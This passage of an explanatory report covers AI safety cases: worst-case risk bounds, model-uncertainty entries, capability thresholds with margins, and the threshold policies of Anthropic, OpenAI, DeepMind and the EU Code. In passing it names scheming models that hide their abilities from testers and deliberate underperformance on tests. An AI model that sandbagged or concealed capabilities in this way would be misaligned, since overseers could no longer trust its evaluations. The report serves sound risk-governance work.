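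As a check, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions that had appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's forecasters, meaning they were closer to how often the events happened, even though the forecasters sometimes had more than six months of extra information. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

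The panel then estimated the probability of each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the possibility that a scheming model could hide its abilities even from testers who fine-tune it. If these probabilities were right and the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers would deal with most of the eight before relying on such a case.

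Across ten repetitions of the exercise, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points. The estimates are therefore reproducible but not necessarily accurate, because copies of the same model share its mistakes. The Metaculus test doesn't show that they are accurate either, because its questions had clear answers, whereas a defeater such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" can be true to almost any degree. A newer model would probably forecast better, but the defeaters would still have to be worded more precisely.

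### How much risk does 5% doubt allow?

Suppose the fictional developer finishes its safety case and is 95% confident that the yearly risk is at most 0.0001. It would be natural to use 0.0001 when deciding whether to release the system, or perhaps 0.001 to be safe.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how British nuclear experts seem to have reasoned about the Sizewell B reactor's protection software in the early 1990s. The software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 times that it was needed. The experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, so regulators accepted a revised safety case that allowed 1 failure in 1,000. At one stage, the experts appear to have thought that reasonable confidence in the stronger claim made it safe to treat the weaker one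 as true.

Bishop and colleagues worked out what such confidence really supports. Let y be the claimed limit on the failure probability and x the doubt, which is the probability that the true value is above y. Nothing else is known. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is right and 1 if it's wrong, so

chance of failure ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the fictional developer, x is 0.05 and y is 0.0001:

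0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005 = 0.050095

95% confidence in a risk of 0.0001 supports an upper bound of only about 0.05, which is fifty times the tolerance. Nearly all of that bound comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong, so even a claim of zero risk would leave it at 0.05. The developer would need to be 99.91% confident in its present claim to meet the tolerance. This calculation uses the earlier formula for unsound arguments and assumes that catastrophe is certain if the argument fails.

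Assuming certain failure is very pessimistic, and experts' real beliefs are usually less extreme. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked 12 experts to judge a safety-critical system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than 1% of the time. Their answers implied an average failure probability of about 1%, whereas the worst-case formula would have given 11%. Even if the bound for the fictional system were too high by the same factor, the risk would still be about 0.005, five times the tolerance.

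### Tightening the bound

A good record helps a great deal, because even one year without a catastrophe rules out certain failure. Bishop and colleagues derived a second formula that takes such a record into account. For the fictional system, it gives these figures:

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest risk in the following year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.0019 |
| 21 | 0.00098 |

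The developer would reach the tolerance after 21 years, compared with about 3,000 if it relied on the record alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, commercial aviation also combines prior confidence with experience, since testing alone would take around 115,000 years of operation. But the fictional developer's 21-year figure depends entirely on whether the initial 95% confidence was justified. It also holds only if the same system faces the same threats for two decades, and developers replace their models far more often than that.

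A faster way to tighten the bound is to show that, even if the first argument fails, the yearly risk of catastrophe is at most h. The bound then becomes (1 − x) × y + x × h, and the system passes if h is no more than about 1.8%. The developer has to support this limit with something other than the four safeguards, such as evidence that an attacker would also need scarce materials that the system can't help them get.

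The developer could also find a second argument for the same claim. The UK's defense standard recommended this for safety-critical software in 1996, and Bloomfield and colleagues compare it to building fault tolerance into the argument. They observe that such recommendations came with no guidance on how much the second argument helps. With the worst-case bound, we can calculate it if the arguments are independent and each has a 5% chance of being wrong:

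| What the developer has | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|
| One argument | 0.050 |
| One argument, with a limit of 1% if it fails | 0.0006 |
| Two independent arguments | 0.0026 |
| Three independent arguments | 0.0002 |
| Two independent arguments, with a limit of 30% if both fail | 0.00085 |

Two arguments aren't enough without a limit on the harm, and they help much less if both use the same threat model. Suppose each argument's 5% doubt includes a 1% chance that the shared threat model is wrong. The bound then rises from 0.0026 to about 0.012. A second set of tests based on the same threat model would therefore add less than a modest argument based on a different one.

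### An entry for model uncertainty

A developer can collect these results in a short entry attached to the claim that its threat models cover every route that matters. The fictional developer's entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main model | Four independent safeguards, with a stated risk of 0.0001 a year against a tolerance of 0.001 |
| Rival models considered | Stronger safeguards (0.00001) and a shared weakness (0.005), with the name of whoever proposed each, and the reasons for rejecting any others |
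| Spread | About 0.005, with the highest estimate 50 times the stated risk |
| Break-even values | The risk reaches the tolerance if a flaw disables all four safeguards once in 1,100 years, or if the argument has a 9% chance of being unsound and the risk would then be 1% |
| Shared causes | The filter and the monitoring use some of the same training data, one administrator account can switch off all four safeguards, and nobody has tested the four together |
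| Unlisted pathways | A fixed allowance of 0.0001, which doesn't shrink when the safeguards improve |
| Challenger | A named person outside the team, the objections that remain open, and that person's authority to delay the release |

With this entry, the safety case fails because the shared-weakness model is an unresolved defeater, and testing one safeguard at a time can't resolve it. The developer could test all four safeguards together, rebuild one so that it shares nothing with the others, or ask whoever is responsible for the release to accept the doubt openly. Without the entry, the same safety case might have passed with an estimated risk of one-tenth of the tolerance.

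The wording of the entry also matters. Barrett and colleagues cite medical research in which patients were more willing to accept a treatment when told the chance of having no side effects than when told the chance of having some. They recommend the negative framing for executives. The entry should therefore describe a 5% chance that the argument is wrong rather than a 95% chance that it's right.

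### Paper safety and false precision

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) would probably consider such an entry insufficient. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that safety cases for frontier AI have departed from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Much of the AI work is instead done after development, to argue that a finished system is safe to release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of that process.

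They also criticize the cyber template for not explaining why its evidence is enough to support its claim about novel attacks. This is a fair objection, and Barrett and colleagues' seven-day argument partly answers it. But a fast shutdown helps only if the monitoring notices the attack, and a developer can't easily estimate how often its monitoring would miss an attack nobody has imagined.

Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. The term appears in a source they cite, the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan. A model-uncertainty entry could easily become paper safety. A developer that writes the entry in the week before release will be under pressure to find rival models that don't change the conclusion.

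Two practices that Feakins and colleagues recommend would help. One is keeping a hazard log, a running record of hazards and the actions taken against them. The developer could start the entry when it begins designing the system and record each rival model as someone proposes it, so that a reviewer could see which models were dropped and why. The other is naming a risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. That person shouldn't also be the challenger, whose job is to find reasons not to accept that risk.

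Another worry is that numbers make weak evidence look strong. Goemans and colleagues left their top claim qualitative because they thought a numerical limit would imply more precision than test results can yet support. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Graydon and Holloway, which found that methods for quantifying confidence could give implausible results and that proponents usually illustrated these methods with examples instead of testing them.

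An executive who sees "95%" as the confidence figure for a whole safety case may not realize that it came from multiplying dozens of guesses. This is a good reason not to publish such a figure. The objection is weaker for break-even values, which aren't estimates of the risk and usually need only one significant figure.

A developer that leaves out the numbers is still making the judgment. If the fictional developer is 95% confident in its stated risk and calls the system acceptably safe, it is implicitly assuming that the yearly risk would be below about 1.8% if that estimate is wrong. Readers can't dispute that assumption unless the developer writes it down.

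## Setting capability thresholds with a margin for model error

A developer that sets a capability threshold assumes that the risk below it is tolerable. Checking this assumption requires a curve that relates capability to risk, like the ones SaferAI built from expert estimates.

### The curve behind a threshold

Suppose the fictional developer measures dangerous ability with a test, and its main model implies that

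yearly risk = 10^(−6 + 0.05s)

where s is the test score. A system that scores 0 has a yearly risk of one in a million, and every 20 points multiply the risk by ten. The risk reaches the tolerance of 0.001, or 10^(−3), when −6 + 0.05s = −3, which gives s = 60. The fictional system's stated risk of 0.0001 corresponds to a score of 40. If scores rise by 5 points a month, the developer has four months before it must act.

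Now suppose a critic thinks that every risk on this curve is ten times too low. The critic's curve starts at 10^(−5) and reaches the tolerance at a score of 40, where the system already is. A robust threshold has to hold under both curves, so the developer finds the score at which each model reaches the tolerance and takes the lowest:

threshold under one model = (log₁₀(tolerance) − a) / b

robust threshold = lowest such threshold in the model set

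Here a is the exponent at a score of 0 and b is the slope. The margin for model error is the 20 points between 60 and 40, which correspond to four months.

| Curve | Risk at 20 | Risk at 40 | Risk at 60 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model (a = −6, b = 0.05) | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 60 |
| Ten times higher (a = −5, b = 0.05) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 40 |
| Steeper (a = −7, b = 0.1) | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 40 |

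The steeper curve gives the same risk as the main model at a score of 20, so knowing the exact risk from older systems with that score wouldn't show which is right. But if the steeper curve is right and the developer keeps its threshold at 60, it would be accepting a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe each year.

On the main model's slope, a margin of log₁₀(k) / 0.05 points covers an underestimate of the risk by a factor of k. The Basel multiplier of 3 would require a margin of about 10 points, or two months. In the shared-weakness model, the risk is 50 times the stated figure. If that factor applied at every score, the margin would be 34 points and the threshold would fall to 26.

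Taking the lowest threshold is a form of maxmin, so it doesn't account for how plausible each curve is. A developer that prefers averaging can instead use the score at which the weighted average of the risks reaches the tolerance. That score is about 54 with a 10% weight on the critic's curve and the rest on the main model, and about 45 with equal weights. The lowest threshold seems the better choice when real evidence supports the rival curve, because too much caution here would cause a four-month delay, while too little would result in ten times the tolerated risk.

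### Margins for measurement and growth

Even with the right curve, the score may be too low because the testers didn't bring out everything the system could do. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for doing so, such as letting a model try a task several times and keeping the best attempt, though it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. If the fictional developer found that skilled outsiders got scores up to 5 points higher from its systems than its own testers did, it might subtract 5 points from the threshold.

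Scores also rise between tests. If the developer tests once a month and needs another month to strengthen its safeguards, it should allow for two months of growth, or 10 points. Altogether,

score at which to act = 40 − 5 − 10 = 25

Keeping the margins separate helps because different evidence reduces each one. Better testing reduces the measurement margin, more frequent testing reduces the growth margin, and only evidence about the threat models reduces the margin for model error.

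The first two can also conflict. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring a comprehensive assessment every three months and began requiring one after six months of accumulated improvements, or sooner if a model's effective computing power had quadrupled. It had found that the shorter interval made its teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. That is a reasonable trade, but in the fictional case, three extra months between tests would add 15 points to the growth margin. More thorough tests couldn't offset that increase, because the measurement margin is only 5 points.

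The growth margin is also based on scores rising at a steady pace. If AI began to speed up AI research and scores rose by 10 points a month, the 20-point margin for model error would equal only two months of growth, and the growth margin would have to double.

### When no useful threshold exists

The calculation above treated the shared weakness as multiplying the risk by 50 at every score. It could instead add a fixed amount, if the flaw allows catastrophes that depend on something the test doesn't measure:

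yearly risk = 0.0049 + 0.9951 × 10^(−6 + 0.05s)

Under this model the risk is almost five times the tolerance even at a score of 0, so no threshold on this test is safe. The developer has to measure something else or fix the weakness.

A threshold can instead depend on how people use a system, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does for misalignment. Its threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act on their own and to deceive. A system could therefore cross the threshold because somebody gave it more access, even if its test results hadn't improved.

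A test can also measure a real danger but miss an earlier way it could arise. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because its model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) objected that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, and that this could also contribute to the threat. In a threat model that includes partial automation, the risk would start rising at a lower level of capability.

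A threshold can also be so low that every new system has already crossed it. The fictional system scores 40 and should have triggered action at 25. If a critic proposed a curve starting at 10^(−3), the robust threshold would fall to 0. If the developer has to take the same precautions for every system, the test no longer affects its decisions, and the developer is likely to start ignoring the threshold.

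Anthropic had a similar problem with its original threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In 2024 it decided that reaching the level it had chosen didn't require stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests. Responding in stages like this is a good remedy. The fictional developer could test all four safeguards together when a system scored 25, and refuse to release a system that scored above 40 until it had ruled out the critic's curve.

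### Thresholds based on added risk

Thresholds based on marginal risk move when attackers get better tools. Suppose anyone can download another AI system that scores u on the same test. Under the main model, the fictional system's added risk is

10^(−6 + 0.05s) − 10^(−6 + 0.05u)

If the developer applies its tolerance of 0.001 to this difference, the threshold rises with u:

| Score of the downloadable system | Threshold for added risk | Total yearly risk at that threshold |
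|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61 | 0.0011 |
| 60 | 66 | 0.002 |
| 80 | 81 | 0.011 |

In the last row, the developer stays within its tolerance for added risk while the total is 11 times as high.

How much this matters depends on how far downloadable systems lag behind. At 5 points a month, a six-month lag is 30 points, and the developer's system adds 97% of the total risk. With a one-month lag, it adds only 44%. A developer that underestimates the lag will attribute too much of the risk to others. It should also estimate the lag for the specific ability in question, since downloadable systems could be close behind in general knowledge but much further behind in hacking.

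Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023, so newer models from competitors don't make the threshold harder to reach.

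Anthropic can still consider added risk when it decides whether to proceed. If the risk from AI across the industry is high and added risk is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These rules make its reliance on added risk visible but don't limit total risk.

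### How Anthropic sets and revises its thresholds

Anthropic once set a numerical margin. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between current models and a dangerous level of capability. It also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.

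The company dropped the buffer in October 2024 and replaced it with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test results. Its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and it concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be. This was honest about the state of the science, but not knowing how large a margin should be is a poor reason to state none.

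Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. It describes thresholds in words and recommends that developers who cross them make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic says it can't commit to following all of these recommendations on its own.

The threshold for automated AI research is the most precise. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If effective scale, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at the doubled pace.

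Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of progress rather than researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up progress but the overall pace was constant or slowing. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration, which a constant pace doesn't show. This change of threat model is defensible, but it removes a warning in a case where AI already accounts for much of the progress.

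The threshold left almost no margin for measurement error. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR had access to the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. If Anthropic had set the trigger 2% lower, its figures would have met that part of the definition.

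METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't crossed it. This threshold works as an early warning because models can cross it while the risk is still tolerable.

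On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it covers acceleration that the company "observes or expects". This matters because, as Zinner points out, by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic has acknowledged that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after the fact.

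Acting on a forecast serves the same purpose as a growth margin, but outsiders can't tell how large Anthropic's margin is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. That is a fair concern, but Anthropic could probably publish the size of its margin without revealing how it improves its models.

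The policy requires each risk report to explain how Anthropic chose its threat models. Anthropic's August report lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the eight claims that support its misalignment assessment. The assessment depends heavily on this claim, as the cyber safety case does on its completeness claims. The policy doesn't specify how far a threshold should move if the claim is in doubt.

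### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

OpenAI defines its High threshold as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and its Critical threshold as capability that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". An unprecedented pathway has no earlier incidents from which to estimate its risk, so the relationship between capability scores and risk is least certain where OpenAI's strictest commitments begin. OpenAI also listed several areas for which it was still developing threat models, including long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance on tests.

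OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how a developer can allow for uncertain measurements without a formula. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities, and Axios reported that it was slowing the release as a result. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have acted more than three weeks later.

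According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework itself, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. A developer learns most about a threshold when a system gets close to it, but that is also when the developer has the strongest incentive to relax it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some developers had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. A public log of every change, like the one Anthropic keeps, makes it easier to distinguish changes based on what a developer has learned from changes that only weaken its commitments.

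A 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the growth margin described above. It sets "critical capability levels" and, below them, an alert threshold meant to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company could test more often or move the alert threshold if progress made the buffer between the two too small. The framework doesn't give a general formula for the size of the buffer.

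In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. The Code asks them to define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Developers must also estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, though they may do so in words rather than numbers.

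The Code requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for later improvements in capability, tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that attackers might get around. These factors cover measurement error and capability growth well. A wrong threat model would fall under the general requirement to consider the limits of the assessment, but the Code doesn't require developers to compare rival models or specify how large the margin should be. A developer could comply with a margin much smaller than the 35 points in the fictional case.

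### The case for thresholds in words

Anthropic has given good reasons for moving away from fixed tests. Tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or trigger too early, and its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each one beforehand was impractical. Tests also stop registering improvements once models do too well on them. Axios reported that in August 2026, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of one unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If the fictional test stopped registering improvements at a score of 35, no system would ever reach a threshold of 40.

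A description such as "could replace a world-leading specialist" remains meaningful when the test changes, and it is closer to the threat than a score is. The formulas above also depend on a guessed curve. A precise threshold based on a bad curve could be worse than a vague one that leaves room for judgment, especially if the developer trains its systems to stay just below the precise threshold.

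The law may also discourage developers from making numerical commitments. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published frameworks, and breaking a numerical commitment is much easier to prove than breaking a verbal one.

Someone still has to decide whether a model fits a threshold's description. Early in 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR found that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the autonomy tests no longer distinguished between models, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered "no", up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The answers may also be biased, because the employees work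 for the company whose plans depend on the result.

A developer can keep the threshold in words and use numbers to apply it. For each test it currently uses, it would publish the score at which it will act, the curves it considered, the size of each margin, and a date by which it will review them. When a test is no longer useful, the developer replaces the numbers but keeps the threshold. The fictional developer would then have to explain why it was releasing a system that scored 40 when it had promised to act at 25. A critic could also dispute the curve, the margins or the test without arguing about what "a strong argument" means.
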